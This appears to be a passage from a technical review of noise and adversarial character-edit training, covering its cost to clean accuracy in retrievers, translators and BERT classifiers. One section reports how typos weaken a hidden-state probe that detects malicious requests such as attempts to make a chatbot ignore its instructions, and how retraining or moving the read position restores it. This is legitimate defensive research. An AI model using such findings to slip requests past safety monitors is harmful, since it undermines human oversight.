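After training on scrambled words alone, the character CNN was nearly insensitive to letter order, but it still scored higher on clean text than the averaging model did after training on clean text. The CNN scored 39.53 on French and 33.65 on German, and the averaging model scored 34.26 and 27.53. The CNN combines the letters in a thousand ways, while the averaging model combines them in only one. This extra capacity clearly helps on clean text, but these experiments don't show that it reduces the loss from noise.

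### What a typo looks like in different input units

Models differ in the units they read as well as in capacity, and a typo changes some units far more than others. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) gives the example of "information" misspelled as "infromation".

| Input unit | What the model receives for "infromation" | Compared with "information" |
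|---|---|---|
| Whole words from a fixed list | the symbol for unknown words | nothing in common |
| Subword pieces | "in", "fr", "oma", "tion" | four vectors instead of one |
| Letters averaged into one vector | one vector | identical |
| Letters combined by filters | one vector | somewhat different |
| Bytes, the codes that computers store for letters | 11 bytes | two have changed places |

Noise training disturbs clean text differently depending on whether the model reads words, subword pieces or characters. In a whole-word model, a typo rarely changes the vector of a correct word, so the main harm is that the correct word appears less often in training. Subword models are more exposed because the pieces of a misspelled "information", such as "fr" and "oma", also occur in correctly spelled words. An update that teaches the model to read them as parts of "information" also changes how it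 reads those words. In a character model, all words share the same letter filters, so any adjustment to typos slightly affects every clean word.

We can't tell from this reasoning alone which input unit leads to the largest loss of clean accuracy. In Heigold and colleagues' translation models, training on the same noise lowered clean BLEU by 1.2 points with subwords and by 0.1 with characters, which suggests that subwords lose the most. Research on search engines offers a closer comparison of subwords with letter filters, but it leaves out whole words and bytes.

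### Search models trained on misspelled queries

A dense retriever is a search model that turns the query and every passage into vectors and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the query's. Most start from BERT. The standard test, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages and 6,980 evaluation queries. Its usual score, MRR@10, is the average over all queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero when none appears in the top ten.

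*Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2021) introduced typo-aware training for these models. Each training query had a 50% chance of getting a random typo in one of its longer words. The typo was either one of the four usual edits or the replacement of a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Queries average about six keywords, so only about one keyword in twelve had a typo, and the passages had none. The same BERT network encodes both queries and passages, so it still trained on a large amount of clean text.

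On clean queries, the retriever's MRR@10 rose from 0.296 to 0.300, and its top thousand results still contained 94.0% of the relevant passages. Zhuang and Zuccon also trained a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and reorders the retriever's results. Its clean MRR@10 fell from 0.379 to 0.374, equivalent to the first relevant passage slipping from first to second place on about 70 of the 6,980 queries. Neither change in clean MRR@10 was statistically significant. On misspelled queries, the retriever improved from 0.141 to 0.219 and the re-ranker from 0.250 to 0.289.

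In their 2022 paper, Zhuang and Zuccon replaced BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds one vector per word from its letters with a character CNN and so needs no subword tokenizer. With ordinary BERT, a single typo usually changes two or three of a query's tokens, out of about seven. They also introduced self-teaching, which resembles the stability penalty of Namysl and colleagues. The model scores the same passages for the clean query $q$ and for a misspelled copy $q'$, and the loss is

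$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}(s_q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s_{q'}\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(s_q)\big).$$

Here $s_q$ and $s_{q'}$ are the two sets of scores, turned into probabilities. The first term trains the model to match the clean query to the correct passage, and the second penalizes differences between the two sets. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the clean scores fixed in the second term. This removes an ordinary stability penalty's direct incentive to weaken correct predictions on clean text, although the two queries still share all the model's weights. Zhuang and Zuccon found that it also made training more stable.

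Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, then retrained both kinds of model with five methods under the same settings. One method adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of a clean query and its misspelled copy together and pushes those of different queries apart. Dual self-teaching, their own method, also trains the model to find the right query for a given passage and matches the scores for clean and misspelled queries in both directions. The table gives MRR@10.

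| Study and training | BERT, clean queries | CharacterBERT, clean queries | BERT, misspelled | CharacterBERT, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022: clean queries only | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| Typos in some queries | 0.325 | 0.331 | 0.215 | 0.251 |
| Self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.325 | 0.228 | 0.263 |
| Tasawong and colleagues: clean queries only | 0.331 | 0.321 | 0.143 | 0.162 |
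| Typos in some queries | 0.334 | 0.326 | 0.227 | 0.258 |
| Typos and a contrastive loss | 0.335 | 0.330 | 0.234 | 0.263 |
| Self-teaching | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.237 | 0.274 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.332 | 0.260 | 0.288 |

Of the twelve models trained on typos, only one scored lower on clean queries than its clean-trained counterpart, by 0.002. The average gain was 0.003 for BERT and 0.006 for CharacterBERT. These differences are too small to rank the two input units, because the clean-trained BERT models in the two studies already differ by 0.006, and BERT scores higher than CharacterBERT before noise training in only one of them. CharacterBERT has a clear advantage only on misspelled queries, where it scored higher than BERT in every comparison.

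The larger loss that Heigold and colleagues measured with subwords therefore doesn't carry over to retrieval. Their models were randomly initialized and trained with perhaps 20% of the words edited, whereas the retrievers started from pretrained networks and were trained with far fewer words edited. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

The choice of loss can matter more than the input unit. In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) added a contrastive loss to a BERT retriever, and clean MRR@10 fell from 0.331 to 0.321. A second version, which compared each query with all 40 of its misspelled copies at once, scored 0.322. The two models were trained separately and lost almost the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The share of relevant passages in the top thousand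 rose slightly, from 95.3% to 95.7%, so the models still found the right passages but ranked them a little lower. Tasawong and colleagues used a contrastive loss without a drop in clean accuracy. One difference is that they also trained the ranking on misspelled queries, while Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas trained it on clean queries and used misspelled ones only in the contrastive loss.

Tasawong and colleagues varied the number of misspelled copies of each query in dual self-teaching from 1 to 60, and the extra copies did little harm to clean performance. Clean MRR@10 was 0.334 with one copy, 0.336 with 40 and 0.332 with 60, and it never fell below the clean-trained model's 0.331.

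Results on smaller test sets are less uniform. DL-typo has 60 real misspelled queries from a search log, along with their corrected versions. On the corrected queries, Tasawong and colleagues' clean-trained BERT retriever had an MRR of 0.873, and the four noise-trained versions had MRRs between 0.806 and 0.864. A drop of 0.067, the largest, would result if the first relevant passage slipped from first to second place on eight queries. Noise training changed CharacterBERT's MRR by −0.049 to +0.022 on the same queries. Tasawong and colleagues acknowledge a tradeoff for BERT on this set.

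### What pretraining contributes

All of these retrievers were pretrained on large amounts of clean text before they were trained on typos, which may be why they lost so little clean performance. But earlier results show that pretraining is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small loss. The translation models of Karpukhin and colleagues were not pretrained and lost almost no clean BLEU, while the pretrained BERT classifiers of Jones and colleagues lost 3.1 points of clean accuracy.

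Pretraining alone gives a large language model some ability to recover from typos. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard and compared the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token, with those for the clean text. At the typo, the hidden state turned by 43° to 56° on average. About ten tokens later, the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of that. A model that repairs most of the damage within a few words needs little retraining to handle typos, so noise training should have less effect on how it reads clean text.

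David and colleagues then tested the effect of noise training when all the weights of the language model, Llama-3.1-8B, were frozen. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, to recognize malicious requests such as attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. The probe computed a weighted sum of the numbers in just one hidden state, the last layer's at the end of the user's message. The data came from 29 public collections with 168,440 examples, about a third of them malicious.

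The score is the share of malicious requests that the probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With clean training, the probe caught 97.4% on clean text and 85.4% on text with about three small typing errors per message. For noise training, David and colleagues put at least one error in every training message, drawn from four kinds:

- a keyboard typo in the last word
- an added or missing final period
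- a capital letter just before a punctuation mark
- a wrong punctuation mark at the end

The retrained probe caught 97.54% of malicious requests in clean text and 93.84% in text with errors. Retraining raised clean accuracy by 0.14 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation of 0.14 across the five data splits. The gain amounts to about 15 more detections among the roughly 10,900 malicious requests in each test split.

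The probe never trained on a completely clean message, yet its score on clean messages did not fall. But all the errors were near the end of the messages, so most of each message was clean, and only one of the four kinds of error is strictly character noise. Training also could not overwrite anything in the frozen language model, since it changes only the probe's weights.

Changing where the probe reads gave higher accuracy than training it on errors, both on clean text and on text with errors. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and trained a new probe, without typos, to read the hidden state at the end of that text, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. This probe caught 99.26% on clean text and 98.65% on text with errors.

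These scores come from test messages drawn from the same collections as the training data. When David and colleagues held out whole collections, the clean-trained probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious requests across the seven collections that contain both harmless and malicious messages. They did not test the noise-trained probe this way, so the effect of noise training on clean accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of requests is unknown.

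### Varying size alone

Comparisons between models of different sizes usually change something else as well. In the 2021 retrieval experiments of Zhuang and Zuccon, the retriever used the base version of BERT and gained 0.004 on clean queries, while the re-ranker used the large version and lost 0.005. If limited capacity caused the loss, the larger model should have done better, but the two models do different jobs and neither change was significant. Tao and colleagues trained their two language models in different ways. The five models of Kojima and colleagues come from five different developers and show no steady relation between size and the change in clean accuracy. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the advantage of larger models depended on the task.

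Isolating the effect of model size requires training one architecture at several sizes on the same noisy text, with a clean-trained counterpart at each size. Without the counterparts, a larger model's generally higher accuracy on clean text could be mistaken for a smaller drop from noise training.

David and colleagues compared a simple probe, which used a weighted sum, with a small neural network that had a hidden layer of 100 units and about a hundred times as many weights. They kept the data, the language model and the reading position the same. When both probes were trained on clean text, typing errors lowered the detection rate of the simple probe by 12.0 points and that of the larger one by 12.5, a difference well within the variation between splits. The extra capacity did not make the probe less sensitive to typos. They trained only the simple probe on text with errors, so their results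 don't show whether more capacity would reduce the clean-accuracy cost of noise training.

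## Training against worst-case character edits

Training on random typos usually lowers clean accuracy little, as long as most words still appear correctly spelled. Training against a worst-case adversary should lower it more, as it did in the example of "happy" and "sappy". In three studies of classifiers on real text, the effect of training on deliberately harmful character edits ranged from a gain of 0.6 points in clean accuracy to a loss of 5.2. The 5.2-point loss comes from a comparison with a model that probably had a different training schedule.

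### Finding a harmful edit

Adversarial training has to search for new harmful edits to each sentence as the model changes, so the search must be fast. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and testing each would take a separate prediction. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of all of them from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

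Their classifier reads individual characters. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at letter $j$ of word $i$ moves the 1 from place $a$ to place $b$. The backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to every entry in these vectors, including the entries that are currently zero. The estimated change in the loss is therefore a difference between two slopes:

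$$L(\theta,x',y)-L(\theta,x,y)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday as world news with 57% confidence. When the "d" in "mood" is changed to a "P", it labels the item as science and technology with 95% confidence. The attack predicts how much a swap will raise the loss by subtracting the loss's slope for the current letter from its slope for the new one. If the slope were 0.4 for "P" at that position and −0.2 for "d", the predicted rise would be 0.6. The attack computes this difference for every position and every letter and chooses the swap with the largest predicted rise.

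The estimate is rough because it uses a slope, which describes tiny changes, to predict the effect of replacing one letter with another. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, checked it on German sentences in which they had made the replacement estimated to be most harmful in every word. The rank correlation between the estimated and the true rise in loss was 0.61, which is good enough to find harmful edits, but the attack will often miss the most harmful one.

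The method needs a model that reads characters, because a subword tokenizer turns a changed letter into different pieces and there is no gradient through that step. For models such as BERT, researchers therefore make candidate edits and run the model on each. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reduce the number of candidates by first putting a space at each position to see how sensitive the loss is there, then trying every character at only the 20 most sensitive positions. For film reviews with an alphabet of 55 characters, this takes about 214 predictions to choose the positions in an average review and 1,120 to try the characters. Trying every character at every position would take about 12,000.

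### A news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their classifier to sort 120,000 news articles into four topics. Its first stage is a character CNN with the same number and width of filters as Belinkov and Bisk's translation model. The training edits are all replacements, because an insertion or deletion shifts the rest of the word and takes much longer to evaluate. The attack replaces 20% of each article's characters, the rate that gave the best results on development data. It makes all the replacements at once after a single backward pass, and each training batch contains both clean and edited articles.

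The comparison includes two other kinds of training. One adds edits found by replacing characters at random, without using the gradient. The other adds worst-case noise to the character vectors instead of editing the text, so the network trains on inputs that match no actual spelling. The last column can be calculated from the other two if the attack success rate counts only articles that the model originally classified correctly.

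| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 91.73 | 98.16 | 1.7 |
| Clean text and random replacements | 91.40 | 95.63 | 4.0 |
| Clean text and worst-case noise in the character vectors | 91.97 | 87.43 | 11.6 |
| Clean text and replacements chosen by gradient | 92.35 | 69.32 | 28.3 |

Adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 0.62 points, which is 47 fewer errors on the 7,600 test articles. Random replacements lowered it by 0.33 points, or 25 more errors. Each method has only one result, so either difference could shrink or reverse in another run, but there is no evidence here that the more harmful adversarial edits lowered clean accuracy more than the random ones.

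The attack in these experiments is not allowed to turn one vocabulary word directly into another, such as "happy" into "sappy". This rule preserves the meaning of the text.

The trained model is still easy to fool. The test-time attack chooses edits one at a time using a beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits at each step. This search is stronger than the one-pass shortcut used in training, and Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to that difference. Training against the stronger attack would protect the model better, but the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

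### Translation with and without clean sentences

The translation study by Ebrahimi and colleagues is the most useful comparison for clean text because it covers eight kinds of training in three languages. It uses the same data, languages and kind of model as Belinkov and Bisk. For adversarial training, the attack picks the best single edit for every word in parallel and makes new edits in every epoch. This training takes three times as long as normal.

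The attack replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps characters in the same proportions as in collections of human misspellings. These four operations account for 64% of the recorded misspellings in Czech, 70% in French and 80% in German. This attack is also not allowed to produce an existing word, because that could change the correct translation. For example, if it changed the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), a model that translated the edited word as "naked" would be correct.

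The table gives clean BLEU. The last column is the clean-accuracy cost, averaged over the three languages.

| Training text | French | German | Czech | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 | 31.81 | 26.44 | |
| Natural errors | 26.35 | 24.89 | 18.73 | 8.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 33.02 | 27.20 | 22.76 | 4.3 |
| All letters shuffled | 36.06 | 31.01 | 24.23 | 1.5 |
| All three kinds | 34.55 | 29.22 | 22.21 | 3.3 |
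| Four operations, random edits | 34.48 | 28.27 | 22.31 | 3.6 |
| Four operations, edits chosen by gradient, with clean text | 37.15 | 31.81 | 25.53 | 0.4 |
| Gradient-chosen edits, natural errors and shuffled letters | 37.81 | 31.54 | 25.45 | 0.3 |

The four rows below the first repeat the recipes of Belinkov and Bisk with their own script. The loss in clean accuracy is again largest for natural errors, smaller for keyboard typos and smallest for shuffled letters. The large loss from natural errors is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of training runs.

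Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on gradient-chosen edits lowered clean BLEU by 0.4 points in French and 0.9 in Czech, and left it unchanged in German. Training on random edits lowered it by 3.1 to 4.1 points, but a lack of clean training text is a more likely reason for the larger drop than the edits themselves. The adversarially trained model needed both clean and adversarial sentences to reach a good clean BLEU, although work on images had suggested that adversarial examples alone would be enough. They mention clean sentences only for the adversarial training, so the random-edit model probably had none. If so, the two models differed in both the choice of edits and the presence of clean text.

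The model predictably needs clean sentences in training, since an attack that edits every word leaves almost no correct spellings. The table has no row for training on gradient-chosen edits without clean text, so the loss that the clean sentences prevented is unknown. Based on the rows for keyboard typos and random edits, that loss could be three or four BLEU points.

Training on clean sentences as well didn't make the model worse on misspelled ones. On test text with random edits from the same four operations, the adversarially trained model scored 32.72 in French, 27.38 in German and 20.02 in Czech, compared with 32.62, 27.35 and 19.67 for the model trained on that kind of noise.

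Under the gradient-based attack, the adversarially trained models scored 31.94, 26.51 and 19.42, while the normally trained ones scored between 5.4 and 5.9. These scores probably overstate the adversarially trained models' robustness, because they were trained on the same fast attack. An attacker who may edit every word also hardly needs the gradient. In a test on normally trained models, inserting a character into every French word lowered BLEU to 4.74 when the character was well chosen and to 4.85 when it was random. The difference was larger for replacements, at 4.27 and 6.98. With this many edits allowed, a "worst-case" training sentence may not be much harder than a randomly edited one, which could be another reason the clean-accuracy cost stayed low.

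### BERT and the misspellings that fool it

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their attacker can swap, delete or insert letters inside a word, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. It cannot change a word's first or last letter, and it cannot edit common function words or words shorter than four letters. It tries every allowed edit until one changes the prediction.

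For adversarial training, they collected edited reviews that the current model got wrong, fine-tuned it on a random sample of them, and repeated this with the updated model until accuracy under attack stopped improving on development data. Adversarial training is formally defined as minimizing the maximum loss over allowed edits. Their procedure is looser because any edit that fools the model can enter the training set, whether or not it gives the highest loss. The random-noise baseline adds one randomly edited copy of each review.

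| Model | Clean accuracy | One swap | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal fine-tuning | 90.3 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Random edits added | 90.2 | 68.3 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Word recognizer in front of BERT | 88.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, or about seven more errors per thousand reviews, while training on random edits lowered it by 0.1 points. The gains in robustness were also small. A single swap lowered the normal model's accuracy by 26.2 points, and adversarial training recovered 5.1 of those points, less than one point more than training on random edits did. When the attacker could make two edits of any kind, the adversarially trained model did worse than the normal one.

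Pruthi and colleagues noticed that the training error was low but that the protection didn't extend to attacks on words that were new at test time. The model had apparently learned particular misspellings instead of a general way to read them. If so, the small loss in clean accuracy is weak evidence of how much accuracy real robustness would sacrifice, because the training produced little robustness.

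Their own defense leaves the classifier unchanged. A separate network is trained to predict the correct word from a misspelled one and its context, and BERT classifies the corrected sentence. The version in the last row replaces any word the network can't recognize with the neutral word "a". It lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, more than adversarial training did, but protected BERT far better. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, with only 200 examples, it lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it altered correctly spelled names.

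The protection also depends on the edits the attacker is allowed to make. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained this kind of recognizer and the word clusters of Jones and colleagues for the same task. Clean accuracy was 88.5% with the recognizer and 83.9% with the clusters, compared with 92.4% for unprotected BERT. When the attacker was allowed up to ten edits and could also change first and last letters, insert spaces and use other characters, every attack on either system succeeded.

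### One edit per review with the TRADES objective

This result led Abad Rocamora and colleagues back to adversarial training. Their attack, Charmer, finds a harmful edit by querying the model as described above. It doesn't need a gradient with respect to characters, so it can be used to train any model. They fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, for one epoch on film reviews from SST-2, with the adversary allowed one edit per review. They repeated the training from five random initializations.

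They used the TRADES objective, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. With the notation used here, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S_k(x)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean sentence. The second penalizes the largest difference between the model's prediction on the clean sentence and its prediction on any string within $k$ edits. The weight $\beta$ sets how much robustness counts, and $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training. Unlike the plain adversarial objective, TRADES always includes a clean term, and it uses the correct label only in that term.

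The penalty has the same form as in Namysl and colleagues' stability training, but it applies to the worst edit instead of a random one. The worst edit usually makes the predictions on clean and edited text differ more, so this penalty should push the model harder to weaken correct predictions on clean text.

The table includes a second adversary, TextGrad, which replaces whole tokens. The character attack makes one edit, and the token attack is TextFooler, an existing method that substitutes similar words. Figures after "±" show the spread over the five runs.

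| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of character attack | Success of token attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| TRADES with character edits | 87.20 ± 1.34 | 20.34 ± 1.17 | 95.17 ± 1.15 |
| TRADES with token substitutions | 80.94 ± 0.60 | 67.34 ± 4.87 | 71.36 ± 3.63 |

In the experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, training on character edits lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points. Errors on the 872 test reviews rose from 66 to about 112, or roughly 70%. They conclude that this training "minimally affects clean accuracy", but the loss is minimal only compared with the 11.5 points lost with token substitutions. It is larger than any loss that random typos caused in the same kind of task in the studies discussed so far.

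In return, accuracy under the one-edit attack rises from 33% to 69%. By these figures, the adversarially trained model would have higher overall accuracy than the normal model only if attackers edited more than about one review in eight. This assumes that the attacker always makes the best edit it can find. Ordinary typing errors are rarely the worst possible ones, so they would have to affect a larger share of reviews before the adversarially trained model came out ahead.

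The 5.2 points may not measure only the effect of adversarial training, because the baseline appears to be a downloaded model that others fine-tuned on their own schedule, whereas the adversarially trained models were trained for one epoch. The "standard" row has no spread, although the other two do. Its clean accuracy (92.43%) and token-attack success (95.16%) also match, to the second decimal, the paper's results for a ready-made BERT model from the public TextAttack collection.

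Accuracy on both clean and attacked text rose steadily until the end of training with character edits, so one epoch may not have been enough. The proper baseline would be the same BERT trained for one epoch with the same settings and $\beta=0$. If it scored 91%, the loss in clean accuracy would be 3.8 points instead of 5.2. The loss would disappear only if this baseline scored no more than about 87%, which seems low for BERT on this task. Some of the loss is therefore probably real, and 5.2 points is likely an upper estimate of the clean accuracy lost by training for robustness to one edit in this setting.

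The two adversarially trained models share a training schedule, so the comparison between them is cleaner. Training on token substitutions lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points more than training on character edits, probably because replacing a word can change the correct answer. Given a review that calls a film "a charming and often affecting journey", Charmer changes "charming" to "%harming", which a reader can still decode. TextGrad produces "a dangerous and often affecting travelling", which is no longer clear praise, but training still uses the original label. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks change the meaning of the sentence.

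This resembles merging at the level of meaning. The model learns to give the same answer to texts that should get different ones, which lowers its clean accuracy. With token substitutions, clean accuracy rose for about the first 400 steps and then fell. In *TextGrad* (2022), Hou, Jia and colleagues also describe their training as giving up some accuracy for robustness.

The model trained on character edits was as easy to fool with word substitutions as the standard model, and training on token substitutions made BERT slightly easier to fool with character edits. A user who wanted robustness to both attacks would need to train on both, and these results don't show whether the losses in clean accuracy would add up.

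### Worst-case and random edits side by side

Three of the studies trained models on random and on adversarial edits within the same experiment. The table shows how much performance on clean text fell, in points of accuracy or BLEU. Negative numbers are gains.

| Study and task | Cost of random edits | Cost of harmful edits | Clean text in adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, news topics | 0.3 | −0.6 | yes |
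| Ebrahimi and colleagues, translation | 3.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | 0.1 | 0.7 | yes |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, film reviews | not tested | 5.2, probably less | yes, as a separate loss term |

Harmful edits lowered clean accuracy more than random ones in only one of the three direct comparisons, by 0.6 points. In the translation study, the extra clean sentences probably explain most of the advantage of the harmful edits. Adversarial training with clean text thus lowers clean accuracy about as little as random noise did for Karpukhin and colleagues and for Srivastava and Chiang, except in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on film reviews.

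The number of edits doesn't explain that exception. The BERT model with the largest drop had at most one edit per review, while the news classifier trained on texts with a fifth of the characters replaced and the translation models trained on sentences with an edit in every word. Other differences between the studies could matter more. The news and translation experiments used character models without pretraining and excluded edits that form real words. The TRADES experiment didn't exclude them, and it penalized differences between predictions on clean and edited text, whereas the other studies trained on the correct output for both.

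Forbidding real words seems too small a change to explain five points, since the other words in a review usually still make the sentiment clear after one edit. The TRADES penalty is a more likely cause, because the gentler version that Namysl and colleagues tested also did slightly worse on clean text than training on the labels. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report only one setting. A sweep over $\beta$ and the number of allowed edits, with a baseline trained on the same schedule, would separate these explanations.

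### Models with a guarantee

A certificate proves that no string within a given edit distance changes a model's prediction, whereas an attack can only show that the model fails on some string. Models that allow such proofs are usually less flexible. The network trained on a bound over word substitutions and the model using the word clusters of Jones and colleagues, both described above, lost 8 and 10.1 points of clean accuracy, respectively.

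A newer method makes many copies of the input, deletes each token from each copy with a fixed probability $p$, and classifies the shortened copies. The most common label becomes the prediction. Huang and colleagues introduced the method for sequences in *RS-Del* (2023), and *CERT-ED* (2024) extends it to text classification with more than two classes.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose an attacker changes $r$ tokens. With probability at least $p^r$, the random deletion removes every changed token, and what remains is exactly what could have remained of the original text. The share of copies that vote for a label can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$. With two classes, a label with vote share $\mu$ on the original text is safe as long as

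$$\mu-(1-p^r)>\tfrac12.$$

A higher deletion rate allows more edits but leaves the classifier with less text. The table applies the inequality to a 20-token sentence in the best possible case, when all the copies agree.

| Deletion rate | Tokens left on average | Most token edits the guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 2 | 6 |
| 95% | 1 | 13 |

Clean accuracy falls because of the middle column, since the classifier has to label even a correctly spelled sentence from the words left in it. Two words may be enough to recognize sports news but are rarely enough to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The copies would also agree less as the text got shorter, so the guarantees in the last rows cannot be achieved for most sentences.

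When a guarantee covers a fixed number of token edits, the number of typos it covers depends on the tokenizer. If the tokens are whole words, a typo inside a word counts as one edit. With a subword tokenizer, a typo that turns one piece into three counts as three edits, one replacement and two insertions, so a guarantee for three token edits may cover only one typo.

A fixed deletion rate also suits some texts better than others. At 90%, a 20-word review keeps two words and a 400-word article keeps 40, although both may face the same number of typos. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the rate to the input. Its experiments measure clean accuracy and certified radius, the largest change that provably leaves the prediction intact, and compare the method with a fixed-rate one and with a RoBERTa model that classifies the full text. The full-text model is the right baseline for clean accuracy because the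 difference from it is the accuracy lost in exchange for the guarantee.

A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the model's scores can change, can also provide a guarantee. If one character edit can change each class score by at most $c$, and the winning class leads by $m$, then fewer than $m/(2c)$ edits can't change the prediction. The drawback is that texts a few letters apart must have similar scores, so if the model predicts different labels for two texts $d$ edits apart, their leads can add up to at most $2cd$.

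Such a model could still label both "happy" and "sappy" correctly, with a small lead for each and no robustness guarantee for either. A Lipschitz bound therefore doesn't, in principle, force the clean-text errors that robust training against a one-letter adversary does. But it constrains the whole network, and a network that can change its scores only slowly may fit ordinary text less well in practice.

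## When scores on clean text rise

Models with a robustness guarantee lose clean accuracy, but some models that only train on edited text gain it. Ebrahimi and colleagues raised their news classifier's clean accuracy by 0.62 points with adversarial training, and Karpukhin and colleagues raised clean BLEU for French by 0.33 with random edits. Noise could cause such gains by preventing overfitting, by adding variety to a small dataset, or by showing the model the same word split into different pieces. These effects should all be largest when data are scarce. But gains this small can also come from chance or a poorly trained baseline.

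### Noise as a penalty on steep slopes

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) works out the effect of adding a little random noise to a network's numeric inputs during training. The network computes an output $y(x)$, and training reduces its squared distance from a target $t$. Before each use of an example, the training procedure adds a random vector $\xi$ to the input. The coordinates of $\xi$ are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$.

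Bishop first writes the output at the noisy input as the clean output plus corrections that depend on the network's slopes and curvature. He then squares the error and averages it over the noise. Every term with a single coordinate of $\xi$ averages to zero. Apart from the ordinary error, this leaves $\eta^2$ times two terms: one contains the squared slopes, and the other multiplies the curvature by the error $y-t$. At the best solution, the output nearly equals the average target for that input, so the errors cancel and the curvature term drops out. To this order of approximation, training with noise has the same solution as minimising

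$$E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\int\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 p(x)\,dx,$$

where $E$ is the ordinary error and $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs. The second term penalises steep slopes. A penalty that keeps a model simple in this way is called a regularizer.

Fitting a straight line shows when the penalty helps. Suppose the true slope is 2, the inputs have an average square of 1, and $\eta^2$ is 0.1. Training with noise then gives the slope estimate from ordinary training divided by 1.1. With unlimited data, the result is 1.82 instead of 2, so noise can only hurt. With few examples, the ordinary estimate varies by chance, and dividing it by 1.1 also shrinks that variation. If $v$ is the variance of the ordinary estimate, noise changes the average squared error of the slope from $v$ to $v/1.21+0.033$. Noise therefore reduces the error when $v$ is above 0.19 and increases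 it once more data bring $v$ below that.

Bishop's result doesn't apply directly to typos, because one wrong letter replaces whole input vectors and the change is neither small nor zero on average. The closest equivalent for text is the formula of Xie and colleagues, in which random word replacement mixes each prediction with the word's overall frequency. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes noise as averaging the target function over nearby inputs. It also notes that the network needs many more presentations of the examples to average out the noise. A model trained on noise may therefore need a longer run than its baseline, which complicates comparing the two.

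### Variety or just more training

Making many copies of a training sentence with different typos adds both variety and training steps, and either might help the model. To separate the two effects, Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, compared training on modified sentences with training on plain copies of the originals. They fine-tuned BERT on 10 or 20 examples from each of five classification tasks and repeated every experiment 15 times.

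They first trained the baseline without added data more carefully, tuning the learning rate and stopping only after 50 epochs without improvement. On film reviews, this alone raised accuracy to 60.6%, from 52.9% in earlier work. After that, the modified sentences hardly helped. With 10 starting examples, the average score was 51.1 for the baseline, 51.0 with plain copies, 50.9 with random word edits and 50.5 with inserted punctuation. With 20 examples, the scores were 56.6, 57.6, 57.8 and 56.2. Adding real examples instead raised the averages to 66.1 and 70.7, so the baseline still had plenty of room for improvement.

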